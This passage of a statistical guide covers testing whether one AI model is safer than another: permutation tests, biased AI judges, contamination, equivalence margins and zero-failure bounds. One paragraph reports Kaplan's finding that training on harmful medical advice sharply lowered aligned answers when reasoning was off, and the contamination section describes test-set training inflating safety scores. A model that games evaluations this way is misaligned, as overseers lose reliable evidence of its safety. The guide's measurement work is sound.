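The developer can avoid this error by averaging each model's answers to a prompt and flipping the sign of the difference between the two averages, so that all of a model's answers to a prompt move together. Like other whole-cluster tests, this test is exact if the two sets of answers are exchangeable, but it needs many prompts if only the average failure rates are equal.

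This applies when the prompts are a sample and the developer wants to draw a conclusion about the population they came from. For a conclusion about a fixed list of prompts, a different shuffle is better. Take again the long list on which the models' failure probabilities are 0.6 and 0.2 for half of the prompts and reversed for the other half, but let each model answer every prompt ten times. The false rejection rates at the 5 percent level are:

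| What the analyst shuffles | Prompts are a random sample | Conclusion covers only these prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Each model's whole set of ten answers | 5% | below 0.01% |
| Each pair of answers separately | 30% | 2% |
| All 20 answers to a prompt, dealt at random to the two models | 33% | 3% |

When the list of prompts is fixed, swapping the models' whole sets of answers to a prompt is so conservative that the test has very little power. Randomly shuffling each prompt's 20 answers between the models avoids most of this loss. This shuffle gives an exact test under the stricter null hypothesis that the models behave alike on every prompt, because each prompt's 20 answers are then independent draws from one distribution.

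In *Follow the leader(board) with confidence*, Wein, Homan and colleagues (2023) used this stricter null hypothesis and simulated it by pooling two systems' responses to each item. They compared six ways of resampling items, responses or both on simulated tests with 1,000 items and five responses per item. They found that response variance had a large effect on the estimated p-values. A report should therefore state whether its p-value refers to new prompts, new answers to the same prompts, or both.

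### Different numbers of answers

Suppose a developer recorded one answer per prompt from the old model last year and now records ten from the new model, and both models fail 10 percent of the time on every prompt. The old model's observed failure rate on a prompt is 0 or 1, while the new model's is usually 0, 0.1 or 0.2. The new model's rate minus the old model's is therefore often slightly positive and occasionally very negative. If six prompts show a difference, there is a 39 percent chance that all six favor the old model. The sign-flip test then gives a p-value of 0.031, and the developer wrongly concludes that the new model is less safe.

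Studentization leaves the p-value of a paired sign-flip test unchanged, so it does not help. Blocking by prompt helps if the null hypothesis is that the models behave alike on every prompt. For each prompt, the analyst pools the new model's ten answers with the old model's one and picks one of the 11 at random to count as the old model's, which gives an exact test. If the hypothesis concerns only average failure rates, the analyst can pick one of the new model's ten answers to each prompt at random and use the exact McNemar test, but this discards the other nine. With many prompts, it is better to keep all the answers and use a normal approximation. Wang's estimators handle the unequal numbers of answers by giving each model its own response noise term, divided by that model's number of answers.

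A scoring rule that marks a prompt as failed if *any* answer is harmful requires equal numbers of answers from both models. In this example, the old model would fail on 10 percent of prompts and the new one on 65 percent, and no adjustment of the test can correct for that.

### Different settings and dates

On ARC-Easy, Li and Ni found that Qwen2-1.5B was 3.8 percentage points less accurate than Llama-3.2-3B when the prompt contained no solved examples, but 16.6 points more accurate when it contained two. They found 16 such reversals across four benchmarks. Averaging the two settings hid 15 of them because the average showed only one model ahead. The format of the examples also mattered, as Llama's accuracy on ARC-Easy dropped when the two examples were in the question itself, but not when they were earlier turns of a chat.

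If one model ran without examples and the other with two, a permutation test cannot separate the effect of the model from that of the setting. Studentization and blocking cannot fix this, because the model and the setting always change together. The developer has to run both models under the same settings. Li and Ni propose deciding in advance which settings to average over. If the reported result names a setting, as in "accuracy with two examples", they compare the models separately at each value of that setting. They average over interchangeable choices, such as the wording of the instructions, using the same set of choices for every model.

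Temperature can have a similar effect. In Broadwater's study, GPT-OSS-20B's failure rate fell from about 8 percent at temperature 0 to about 3 percent at 0.8, while the other three models' rates changed little. Temperature can also change how often repeated answers agree, even if the average failure rate stays the same. A model whose ten answers always agree scores 0 or 1 on a prompt, while one whose answers vary can score in between, so their sets of answers are not exchangeable.

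The date of a run matters because a provider may update a model or its filters, and a heavily loaded service may cut answers short. Either can shift all of one model's answers together. If each model ran only once, the data contain just one independent unit for this kind of variation, so no test can allow for it. A better design divides the prompts among several sessions and runs both models in each session, in random order. Disturbances that affect both models equally then cancel. If a disturbance might affect only one model, the developer should swap the model labels for all the answers in a session together.

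### Missing and refused answers

Evaluators often drop responses that they cannot score. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), which compares AI graders, excludes abstentions and most failed calls when computing accuracy, so two graders' accuracies cover the same cases only in paired comparisons. Pairing does not remove bias if what the model did affects whether its response gets a score.

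Suppose two models each produce harmful responses to 30 of 300 prompts, independently, but the grading software crashes on half of the new model's harmful responses because they are long. If the developer drops those 15 prompts for both models, the new model has 15 harmful responses on the remaining 285 prompts and the old one has about 28. The McNemar test would give a significant result about half the time.

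Studentization and blocking cannot recover the missing scores. The developer can grade those responses again or, better, assign a score to every possible outcome before the test. Permuting is still valid if the models are equally likely to produce each outcome on a prompt, including a missing score, and if each permutation swaps missing markers between models along with the scores. When regrading is impossible, the developer can calculate the p-value twice, first counting all the new model's missing scores as failures and the old model's as safe, then doing the reverse. If both calculations lead to the same conclusion, the missing scores do not affect it.

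Refusals and broken answers require a similar choice. Broadwater's 7.8 percent failure rate for GPT-OSS-20B includes 6.1 percent of answers that the grader classed as gibberish. If only harmful answers count as failures, Gemma failed 4.2 times as often as GPT-OSS. Adding answers without a clear refusal raises the ratio to 11.4, and adding gibberish lowers it to 2.5. A developer who chooses the definition of failure after seeing these ratios is running three tests.

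### Answers that depend on earlier items

If a model answers 300 prompts in one long conversation, its answer to the sixth prompt may depend on how it answered the fifth. Swapping two models' scores on the sixth prompt alone would then combine one model's history with the other's answer, which could never have happened. The same problem arises when an agent keeps notes between tasks, or when an evaluator counts each of 40 steps in one agent run as a separate item. Broadwater's estimates treat answers as independent and do not cover an agent's memory or gradual drift.

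The simplest solution is to clear the conversation and restore the software environment before every item. If the developer also wants to test memory, the whole session is the item. The developer then needs many independent sessions and has to swap the two models' scores by session rather than by individual response. This is a form of blocking, but it cannot help when there is only one session. Studentizing across items does not help either, because the usual standard error ignores dependence between items.

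### When the judge treats two models differently

Most safety evaluations use an AI judge to grade the responses. Suppose it flags a share s of the truly harmful responses and, by mistake, a share f of the safe ones. A model with a true failure rate R then has an observed failure rate of

f + (s − f)R.

If s and f are the same for both models, equal true rates give equal observed rates. The judge's errors then make real differences look smaller but do not create false ones. The judge can create false differences if it favors one model's style. Suppose both models truly fail 10 percent of the time and the judge catches 90 percent of the harmful responses from each, but it wrongly flags 5 percent of the old model's safe responses and 10 percent of the new model's. The observed failure rates are then 13.5 and 18 percent. If the two models' scores are independent, a test at the 5 percent level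 falsely reports a difference in safety more often as prompts are added, about a third of the time with 300 prompts and 79 percent of the time with 1,000.

No permutation test can detect this bias from the scores alone. A perfect judge grading two models with true failure rates of 13.5 and 18 percent could produce the same table of scores. The p-value depends only on the table, so it would be the same in both cases.

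A biased judge can also hide a real difference. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, a simulated change to a writing assistant improves its texts by 1.5 points on a 25-point scale but makes them shorter. With a judge that rewards length, the estimated change is −0.08 points, which is not significant. After correction with 15 human labels per version, the estimate is a gain of 1.43 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.53 to 2.32. The judge's high agreement with the human labels, an intraclass correlation of 0.83, did not reveal the bias.

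*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) first tests whether a judge's ratings stay consistent when typos, line breaks and synonyms are introduced into its instructions, and only then compares them with human ratings. Consistency alone isn't enough, because a judge that always favors the same style could easily pass the first test.

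### Correcting judged scores with human labels

Prediction-powered inference, which corrected the AI graders' essay scores with human labels, can also correct a comparison of two systems on the same prompts. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* gives the formula:

corrected difference = λ × (average judge difference on unlabeled prompts) + average of (human difference − λ × judge difference) on labeled prompts.

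The weight λ determines how much the judge contributes. If humans label a random sample of the prompts, the two judge terms cancel on average, so for any fixed λ the estimate is unbiased relative to the human scores, however biased the judge is. In tests on machine translation, confidence intervals that relied on an AI judge alone contained the true difference in human scores about 30 percent of the time, instead of the intended 95 percent. The corrected intervals contained it close to 95 percent of the time.

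In simulations with heavy-tailed scores and few labels, the paper's permutation version was more reliable but less powerful than the usual normal approximation, which rejected too often.

The labels have to meet several conditions, which *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* sets out. Humans should label a random sample of prompts and grade every model's response to each of them. The developer must not have used these prompts to tune the judge. The paper recommends at least 30 labels per model, and its software reports no corrected result with fewer than 15. If N_lab of N prompts have human labels, and ρ is the correlation between judge and human scores that suits the test, the labels are worth about

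N_lab / [1 − ρ²(1 − N_lab/N)]

labels without a judge. With 30 labels among 300 prompts and ρ² = 0.4, that is about 47. Below a ρ² of 0.2, the paper considers the judge not worth using.

Thirty labels are too few when failures are rare. If a model fails 5 percent of the time, more than a fifth of samples of 30 will contain no failures, so those samples can't be used to measure how often the judge misses one.

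Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, address the related problem of certifying that one model's failure rate is below a limit. They estimate s and f from human labels, use the formula above to convert the limit into the rate at which the judge would flag responses, and lower that rate to allow for the uncertainty in both estimates. Suppose the limit is 10 percent and humans have graded 200 responses. The judge flagged 18 of the 20 harmful ones and 9 of the 180 safe ones, so s is 0.9, f is 0.05 and the converted limit is 13.5 percent. If the judge then grades 10,000 further responses, the model passes at the 5 percent level only if the judge flags fewer than 10.8 percent of them, which corresponds to a true failure rate of about 6.8 percent. The 200 human labels account for 96 percent of the variance, so having the judge grade more responses would hardly help.

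A developer who uses this method to compare two models needs separate estimates of s and f for each model. Pooling the labels from both models, or reusing last year's labels for the older model, would miss the bias that makes the comparison unfair.

### Contamination

A model's training data may include the test prompts, because the suite is public, or similar prompts that a developer used to teach the model to refuse. Feng and colleagues list such contamination as one reason benchmark scores can mislead.

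Suppose two models both fail on 10 percent of fresh prompts, but the new model has trained on half of the suite's 1,000 prompts and now fails on only 2 percent of those. Its failure rate on the suite is 6 percent, and a test at the 5 percent level finds a significant difference about 91 percent of the time. The new model does fail less often on these prompts, but the developer wants to know about prompts it has not seen, on which the two models are equally safe. Repeated answers, studentization and perfect grading would not fix this error, because the scores are correct.

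Blocking helps only if the developer knows which prompts the model has seen. A better design is to publish a random half of the prompts and keep the rest private, with all versions of a prompt in the same half. Random assignment then makes the labels "public" and "private" exchangeable if publication has no effect. After a new model comes out, the developer can shuffle these labels across groups of related prompts to get an exact test of whether publication changed the model's scores. The private half still gives a fair comparison between models, as long as nobody trains on it.

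## Does controlling false alarms show that a model is safe?

Controlling false alarms does not show that a model is safe. Bonferroni, Holm and max-T limit the chance of reporting a difference between two equally safe models, but not the chance of overlooking a hazard on which the new model is worse. To get evidence of safety, a developer has to choose a different null hypothesis, so that the test limits the chance of passing an unsafe model.

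### The claim determines the null hypothesis

A test supports a claim by rejecting its opposite, so each claim about a model needs its own null hypothesis.

| Claim | Null hypothesis | Result of a false rejection | Result of failing to reject a false null |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new model is worse on fraud. | Both models fail equally often on fraud. | A false alarm | A real regression goes unnoticed. |
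| Fraud is below its limit. | The fraud failure rate is at or above the limit. | An unsafe model passes. | The developer holds back a safe model. |
| Every hazard is below its limit. | At least one hazard is at or above its limit. | An unsafe model passes. | The developer holds back a safe model. |

Only the first row is the usual no-difference test. Feng and colleagues use an imperfect judge to certify a model, and their null hypothesis is the one in the second row, so their test limits the chance of certifying an unsafe model to 5 percent.

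A suite can be large enough to support one claim but too small to support another. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) considers AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests. If one model fails on 1 percent of such requests and another fails on half as many, a test has only a 22.6 percent chance of detecting the difference. But a model with a 1 percent failure rate would have only a 0.5 percent chance of passing all 520 requests, so passing them all is strong evidence that a model's failure rate is below 1 percent.

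### What a non-significant result leaves open

In *Establishing equivalence or non-inferiority in clinical trials*, Wellek and Blettner remind medical researchers that a negative result in an ordinary two-sided test does not prove that two treatments are equivalent. The test may have had too little power.

In the comparison on 300 fraud prompts, the models disagreed on 20. If the new model's true probability of being the one that fails in a disagreement is 75 percent, its failure rate is 3.3 percentage points higher than the old model's. The exact McNemar test rejects at the 5 percent level if the new model has at least 15 of the 20 failures. Under the binomial distribution, this happens 62 percent of the time, so the developer would miss the regression 38 percent of the time.

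Correcting for five hazards makes a miss more likely, because it lowers the threshold for each p-value to 0.01:

| Test, with 20 disagreements | Failures by the new model needed | Power for a rise of 3.3 points | Power for a rise of 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sided, uncorrected | 15 | 62% | 25% |
| Two-sided, Bonferroni for five hazards | 17 | 23% | 4% |
| One-sided, Bonferroni for five hazards | 16 | 41% | 12% |

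With the two-sided test, the correction raises the chance of missing the larger regression from 38 to 77 percent. A one-sided test recovers some of the lost power by testing only for regressions. Kübler and colleagues use one because they only want to know whether a compressed model has become worse. Max-T can also recover power when the hazards are correlated, but it still requires stronger evidence than an uncorrected test.

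More prompts help too. For a true difference δ and a disagreement rate p, Kübler and colleagues approximate the power with N prompts as

1 − Φ(z − δ√(N/p)),

where z is the critical value, 1.96 for an uncorrected two-sided test. With δ = 3.3 points and p = 6.7 percent, the developer needs about 470 prompts for 80 percent power without a correction and 700 with Bonferroni for five hazards.

In their results, correcting for multiple tests could hide a possible regression. One compressed version of Llama-3.3 70B scored 0.29 points lower than the original on 20,282 questions, with a p-value of 0.025. A Bonferroni correction for the four compressed versions of that model would raise the p-value to 0.10, and this version would pass.

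A model may have changed even if no single comparison is significant. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) requested the same dated version of GPT-4.1 in September 2025 and a year later, and compared nine contrasts in how it treated different groups of people. No single change was significant after Holm's correction, although the joint pattern and the results for individual calls pointed to a change. Equivalence tests ruled out a standardized change of 0.2 or more in five of the contrasts. For the other four, the data neither established a change nor ruled out one that large.

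### Testing for "not much worse"

No finite sample can prove that two failure rates are exactly equal. The developer can instead fix a margin m, the largest increase it would accept, and test the null hypothesis that the new model's failure rate is higher by m or more. Rejecting it establishes non-inferiority. In large samples, the test rejects at the 5 percent level if

observed increase + 1.645 × standard error < m.

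On the 300 privacy prompts, the new model alone failed 12 and the old model alone failed 8, an increase of 1.3 points. With 20 disagreements, the standard error is about 1.5 points. The no-difference test gave a p-value of 0.50, but the data are still compatible with an increase of up to 3.8 points. Even a 10–10 split would be compatible with an increase of 2.5 points. To pass with a margin of 2 points, the new model would have to do slightly better than the old one, failing at most 9 of the 20 prompts on which they disagreed. If the two models were equally safe, this would happen only 41 percent of the time.

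An equivalence test also rules out a *decrease* of m or more. The usual version, called TOST for "two one-sided tests", runs a one-sided test in each direction at 5 percent and requires both to reject. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, applied it to published comparisons between compressed models and their originals, with a margin of 2 points:

| Comparisons | Equivalent within 2 points | Significantly different | Neither |
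|---|---|---|---|
| 1,398 with older community-made versions | 4.9% | 26.5% | 69.2% |
| 309 with newer versions from one company | 17.2% | 6.1% | 77.7% |

Most of these evaluations were too small to support either conclusion. Singh also examined 16 public claims that a compressed model performs as well as its original, and none included a numerical margin declared in advance.

Singh's formula for the number of items needed is (1.645 + 0.84)² p/m², assuming the true difference is zero. With a disagreement rate p of 6.7 percent and a margin m of 2 points, that is about 1,030 prompts. This gives 80 percent power for a one-sided test, but not for TOST, as Singh claims. In TOST, each of the two tests would fail 20 percent of the time, so both would succeed only 60 percent of the time. TOST needs about 1,430 prompts for 80 percent power. A safety evaluator can usually use the one-sided test, since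 a fall in harmful responses is no reason to hold back a model.

Analysts often carry out TOST by checking whether a 90 percent confidence interval lies inside the margins. Berger and Hsu (1996), in *Bioequivalence trials, intersection-union tests*, warn that this check is not always equivalent to TOST at the 5 percent level. For example, a valid 90 percent interval could miss the true value 8 percent of the time on one side and 2 percent on the other, and the check could then pass an unacceptable model 8 percent of the time.

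Choosing the margin requires a judgment about harm that statistics cannot supply. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), which tests whether the software around a model changes its safety scores, uses 2 points as the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a deployment decision. It found equivalence in 4 of 12 comparisons. The overall effect of one kind of software, ReAct, was both significant after Holm's correction (p = 0.017) and equivalent to zero within 2 points. This can happen because a precise test can detect a difference too small to matter.

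The paper also notes that a margin of 2 points means something different when the baseline is 98 percent than when it is 70 percent. If the old model fails on 1 percent of prompts, a margin of 2 points lets the failure rate triple. Five successive releases, each up to 2 points worse than the last, could also raise the failure rate by up to 10 points without failing a comparison. Comparing every release with the same reference model, or with an absolute limit, prevents this.

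When two models almost never disagree, the disagreement rate gives a simpler test, because their failure rates cannot differ by more than the share of prompts on which they disagree. *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (Kadadekar, 2026) studied a technique in which a small model drafts text and a larger one verifies it. For three pairs of models, the technique changed the score on only 2 to 4 of 953 prompts. The McNemar tests could not have been significant, because significance requires at least six disagreements. The small number of changes is better evidence. If the prompts are independent draws, four disagreements in 953 give a 95 percent upper limit of just under 1 percent on the disagreement rate, and therefore on any difference in the scores.

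Kadadekar's equivalence tests with a 3-point margin passed in 25 of 27 comparisons. The other two failed only because both systems had perfect scores, which made the estimated standard error zero. An upper limit on the disagreement rate would have handled these cases too.

An equivalence result applies only to the settings tested. Kaplan trained a model on medical advice that was 75 percent harmful and compared it with a version trained only on correct advice. When the models reasoned before answering questions about self-interest, their shares of aligned answers differed by 1.2 points, with a 95 percent interval from a 3.2-point fall to a 1.4-point rise. With reasoning switched off, the harmful training lowered the share by 30 points.

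### Why plain swaps do not fit these null hypotheses

Swapping model labels is valid when the null hypothesis makes the models interchangeable, but a non-inferiority null allows the new model to be worse. Suppose the models disagree on 6.7 percent of prompts and the new model's failure rate is exactly 2 percentage points higher. Then only the new model fails on 4.3 percent of prompts, and only the old model fails on 2.3 percent, so swapping the labels produces a table with a different probability. The developer can test a claim about one model's absolute failure rate with the binomial distribution, since there are no labels to swap.

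For a non-inferiority test, one remedy is to subtract the margin from every difference before flipping signs. With a margin of 0.02, a prompt on which only the new model fails contributes 0.98, a tie contributes −0.02, and a prompt on which only the old model fails contributes −1.02. If the new model is exactly 2 points worse, these values average zero. For the privacy hazard, the 300 values add up to −2, and comparing this total with the sums obtained by flipping signs gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.33. Ties now affect the result because each one is some evidence against a difference as large as the margin.

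This test is no longer exact, because 0.98 and −1.02 are not symmetric about zero. But the values still average zero, so the test is valid in large samples by the sign-flipping theorem of Hemerik, Goeman and Finos.

Similar methods exist for independent samples. *Testing for equivalence* (2018) adds the margin to every score in one sample and then shuffles the group labels. Shuffling is exact if the two distributions differ only by that shift, which is plausible for some continuous measurements but impossible for 0/1 scores. The paper runs one such test in each direction and finds the method needs large margins to detect equivalence. *A studentized permutation test for three-arm trials in the 'gold standard' design* (2016) instead studentizes the non-inferiority statistic and proves that the test's error rate approaches the nominal level as the samples grow.

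### When every hazard must pass

A developer who wants to claim that *every* hazard is below its limit can test each one at the full 5 percent, without any correction, and make the claim only if all the tests reject. This is an intersection-union test, and the proof is short:

1. If the claim is false, at least one hazard is at or above its limit.
2. The developer makes the claim only if every test rejects, including the one for that hazard.
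3. That test rejects at most 5 percent of the time, so the developer makes a false claim at most 5 percent of the time.

This result holds regardless of the number of hazards or the correlations between them. *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) explains that the researcher has only one chance to wrongly reject the combined null hypothesis. Drug regulators accept the same reasoning. In an earlier draft of its guidance on trials with several outcomes, the FDA said that requiring a trial to succeed on all its primary outcomes does not inflate the false-positive rate.

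A developer who wants to name whichever hazards pass, even if others fail, does need a correction. If all ten hazards are exactly at their limits and the tests are independent, testing each at 5 percent gives a 40 percent chance of wrongly naming at least one as safe. Bonferroni keeps this chance to at most 5 percent, by the same proof as for differences between models. *PRISM* (2026), a study of interventions on the internal activations of language models, applies this correction by testing each of five separate equivalence claims at 1 percent. Its margin of 7 points was chosen after the main results were known, so the paper labels the analysis exploratory.

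The developer has to choose between the two kinds of claim before seeing the results. If it tests every hazard at 5 percent, sees one fail, and then announces the nine that passed, the 40 percent problem returns.

The intersection-union test can be very conservative. *Power Under Multiplicity Project (PUMP)* (2021) gives the example of two independent tests whose null hypotheses are both true. The probability that both reject is only α², or 0.25 percent when α is 5 percent. *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates* mentions using a looser level for each test to regain power, but a safety evaluator should keep each test at 5 percent because they cannot rule out that one hazard is at its limit while the other is clearly safe. With two hazards, testing each at 22 percent would give a combined error of 5 percent if both were exactly at their limits. But if only one were at its limit and the other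 were clearly safe, the test for the safe hazard would almost always reject, and the developer would falsely claim that the model is safe about 22 percent of the time.

The main difficulty is power, because a safe model has to pass every test. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024), which concerns online experiments, proves that an all-must-pass rule requires adjusting the power of each test but not the significance level. To guarantee a safe model at least an 80 percent chance of passing all ten tests, however the tests are correlated, each test needs 98 percent power.

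Suppose the limit on the failure rate is 2 percent for each of ten hazards, with 300 independent prompts per hazard. A model exactly at the limit has a 1.7 percent chance of at most one failure and a 6.0 percent chance of at most two, so a test at the 5 percent level allows only one. A model with a true failure rate of 0.5 percent on every hazard, a quarter of the limit, passes a single test 56 percent of the time. If the hazards are independent, it passes all ten only 0.3 percent of the time, while a model with a true rate of 0.1 percent passes all ten 69 percent of the time.

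For suites that cover dozens of hazards or behaviors, Hemerik offers a weaker guarantee in exchange for more power. The method assumes that the estimates for the unsafe behaviors are jointly symmetric around their true values, so a behavior exactly at its limit is as likely to appear safer than the limit by a given amount as more dangerous by that amount. Suppose the estimates for 30 of 40 behaviors are below their limits by more than a threshold fixed in advance, and 2 are above theirs by more than the same threshold. The method then estimates that 2 of the 30 are wrongly certified as safe, and the true number is no higher than this estimate with a probability of at least 50 percent.

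Hemerik's procedure for choosing the threshold from the data keeps the *median* share of false certifications below a chosen value, but it does not control the FWER. If every estimate is even slightly below its limit, the procedure certifies every behavior. This may be acceptable for deciding which behaviors to examine further, but it is too weak for a release decision in which one serious failure matters. The symmetry assumption is also doubtful for rare failures, whose counts are strongly skewed.

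### No failures in 300 prompts

Suppose a model produces no harmful response to 300 independent fraud prompts. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^300. The 95 percent upper limit is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5 percent:

1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.99 percent.

The rule of three gives nearly the same answer, 3/300. With Bonferroni for ten hazards, 0.005 replaces 0.05 and the limit becomes 1.75 percent.

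| Prompts per hazard, with no failures | 95% upper limit | With Bonferroni for ten hazards |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 5.16% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1.75% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.53% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.18% |

If a model has no failures on 300 prompts for each of ten hazards, the developer can claim with 95 percent confidence that no hazard's failure rate exceeds 0.99 percent. This joint claim can be false only if the limit is too low for the hazard with the highest true failure rate, which happens at most 5 percent of the time. The wider limit of 1.75 percent is for a developer who reports a separate limit for each hazard, regardless of the results on the others, and wants all ten limits to be correct.

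Resampling the items cannot produce these limits. Every bootstrap sample from 300 zeros contains only zeros, so the bootstrap interval runs from 0 to 0. The usual normal-approximation interval also has zero width because its estimated standard error is zero. Bowyer and colleagues found zero-width intervals in results from a tool-use benchmark with 20 questions. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals, which keep a positive width, and consider the exact Clopper–Pearson interval valid but often wider than necessary. Swapping labels does not help either, because if neither model ever fails, every swap leaves the table unchanged and the p-value is 1, whether the suite has 3 prompts or 3,000.

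A clean result is also weak evidence about very rare failures. A model that fails on one prompt in a thousand will pass all 300 prompts in a test 74 percent of the time. Kaur calculates that it takes about 3,000 prompts to bring this probability below 5 percent, more than any of the eight suites in that study contains. The upper limit on the failure rate applies only to prompts from the same source as the test prompts, and it assumes that the grader catches every failure. If the grader catches only 70 percent of harmful responses, the limit after 300 prompts with no detected failures rises from 0.99 to 1.4 percent.

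Clustered prompts weaken the evidence further. If the 300 prompts consist of ten versions of each of 30 templates, and the model always treats all versions of a template alike, the developer has only 30 independent results, and the upper limit is 9.5 percent. Real clusters usually fall between this extreme and full independence. Kaur advises modeling the dependence directly, because the exact binomial formula requires a whole number of independent trials and an "effective sample size" is only an approximation.

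## Can resampling the items validate an evaluation suite?

Developers may resample a suite's items many times, usually with the bootstrap, before relying on its results. They check whether the failure rates and the ranking of models stay much the same. If so, the suite has enough items for its purpose, but developers cannot tell from resampling whether they are the right items.

### What resampling estimates

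Suppose a developer wants to know how often a model helps with fraud of any kind, but the author of the suite wrote only requests for phishing emails. Let S be the failure rate on the suite, R the rate on all the items that the same source could have supplied, and U the rate on the requests that the developer cares about. The error of the suite is

S − U = (S − R) + (R − U).

Item resampling estimates the typical size of S − R. It cannot estimate R − U, because every resample contains only phishing requests. If the model fails on 5 percent of 3,000 independent phishing prompts, the bootstrap gives a 95 percent interval from about 4.2 to 5.8 percent, but the model may still fail on 12 percent of fraud requests in general. Using a hundred times as many phishing prompts would narrow the interval without moving it closer to 12 percent.

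Psychometrics, the science of measuring mental traits, distinguishes reliability from validity. *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?* (Jo and Wilson, 2025) explains that a reliable test gives consistent results that others can replicate, while a valid test measures what it is supposed to measure. The phishing suite is reliable, but it is not a valid test of helping with fraud.

### The case for resampling

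The best argument for resampling is that a suite cannot be valid without being reliable. Suppose a model's score is the sum of a stable part, T, and random noise unrelated to anything else. Reliability is the share of the variance between models that comes from T. The correlation between the scores and an independent measure of the same hazard is then

√reliability × (correlation between T and that measure),

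so it can never exceed √reliability. If the models' failure rates have a standard deviation of 2.0 points and each rate has a standard error of 1.4 points, about half the variance is noise and the correlation cannot exceed 0.71. Resampling supplies the standard errors, so it can show that a suite is too noisy to be useful.

Leaderboard rankings often change when the items are resampled. On the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, two systems tied for first place with 79.2 percent. When Xu and colleagues resampled the tasks, these two came first only 30.5 and 29.0 percent of the time, and the third-place system came first 26.4 percent of the time. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) examined 394 pairs of neighboring models from different providers on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models. Only three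 of the leads were statistically significant, even without a correction for multiple testing.

However, making a suite more reliable only raises the maximum possible correlation. It does not make T a better measure of the hazard. For example, a grader that counted every long response as harmful could rank models very consistently, but it would be ranking them by response length rather than harm.

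In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) found that weighting questions by their difficulty and by how well they separate strong models from weak ones improved a benchmark's validity. They measured validity by how well a model's rank on one benchmark predicted its rank on another benchmark of the same ability. Choosing questions to suit each model's level improved reliability by making the scores less noisy.

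### Results depend on the mix of items

Resampling keeps the mix of items close to the original. Suppose half of a suite's 10,000 prompts are direct requests and half are role-play. The old model fails on 8 percent of each kind, while the new one fails on 2 percent of the direct requests and 12 percent of the role-play. The new model therefore fails on 7 percent of prompts overall, and if the models fail independently, its 1-point lead is about 2.7 standard errors.

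The new model's lead would disappear if 60 percent of the prompts were role-play, and above that share the old model would look safer. Resampling will not reveal this, because about 95 percent of the resamples contain between 49 and 51 percent role-play.

*Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) measured such an effect on five public benchmarks. Some questions favor certain model families, such as Llama or Qwen, even among models of equal estimated ability. Zheng and Yang identified these questions using models from half of the organizations. They then rescored the other organizations' models on the half of the questions with the least family bias, weighted to preserve the original mix of subjects and difficulty. For comparison, they drew 1,000 random subsets of the same length and mix.

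The overall rankings hardly changed, with rank correlations between 0.90 and 0.95. The table shows the results for pairs of models from different families whose original scores were within one point of each other.

| Benchmark | Pairs that changed order, least biased questions | Pairs that changed order, random questions |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 42.1% | 25.2% |
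| MMLU | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 33.8% | 34.7% |

The random subsets show roughly what item resampling would detect. On four of the benchmarks, changing the composition reversed far more pairs than the random subsets did, and on MMLU-Pro it reversed nearly half. On WinoGrande, the order of close pairs was so unstable that selecting the questions made no difference.

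These results show that a lead of less than a point can depend on which questions a benchmark happens to include. They do not show that the new rankings are better. A question that favors one family may test a skill that the family's developers trained well, and Zheng and Yang caution that they may not have removed every real difference in ability.

The wording of the items can also bias a score. Jo and Wilson treat a model's score on a question as the sum of the model's ability, a wording effect, and noise. If all the questions share a similar style, the wording effects do not cancel out across the benchmark. Adding a constant to the ability and subtracting it from the wording effect leaves the distribution of scores unchanged, so no analysis of the original scores can separate ability from the wording effect.

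Jo and Wilson therefore compared the original questions with many rewordings of each. They tested seven open models on eight tasks and found a systematic bias in 38 of the 56 model-task combinations, by up to 15 percentage points. The direction of the bias varied between models, so subtracting one model's score from another's would not remove it. They propose averaging over the rewordings, which only works if the rewordings represent the ways people would naturally ask the question.

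### Choosing the winner on the same items

Significance tests and bootstrap intervals assume that the developer chose the comparison before seeing the results. If the developer tests ten models and reports the best, its score will probably be too high, because a model can come first through luck as well as ability. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. If ten models each have a true success rate of 77 percent, and their scores on 500 tasks have a correlation of 0.5, the highest score will be about 2 points too high on average.

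Resampling the winner's results alone cannot reveal this, because the resampled scores average out at the observed score, which is already inflated. The analyst has to repeat the selection inside each resample. The method of Xu and colleagues works as follows:

1. Draw m tasks with replacement, where m is smaller than the full number, N. For SWE-bench Verified, m is 268 and N is 500.
2. Find the model with the highest score in this resample, and subtract its score on the full suite.
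3. Average these differences over 5,000 resamples and multiply by √(m/N) to adjust for the smaller number of tasks.

The resamples are smaller because equally good models get slightly different scores by chance. If the resamples are full-size, these chance gaps make the models look less evenly matched than they are. With fewer tasks, the resampling noise outweighs the gaps.

The estimated overstatement was 0.9 points for the leaders on SWE-bench Verified and ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points across 14 benchmarks. Seven of the 13 increases in the top score on SWE-bench Verified in 2025 were smaller than 0.9 points. As a check, Xu and colleagues selected the winner on one half of the tasks and scored it on the other half. The winner's score was 2.38 points too high on average, and the correction reduced this error to 0.73 points.

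### Hidden candidates

The correction only covers the models on the leaderboard. A company may have tested others in private and submitted the best. Yang and Chen mention that Meta tested 27 variants of Llama 4 on a platform where models compete in pairs, and released the best one. Outsiders rarely know how many variants a company has tried, so Yang and Chen calculate how many it could have tried before its published lead would no longer be statistically significant.

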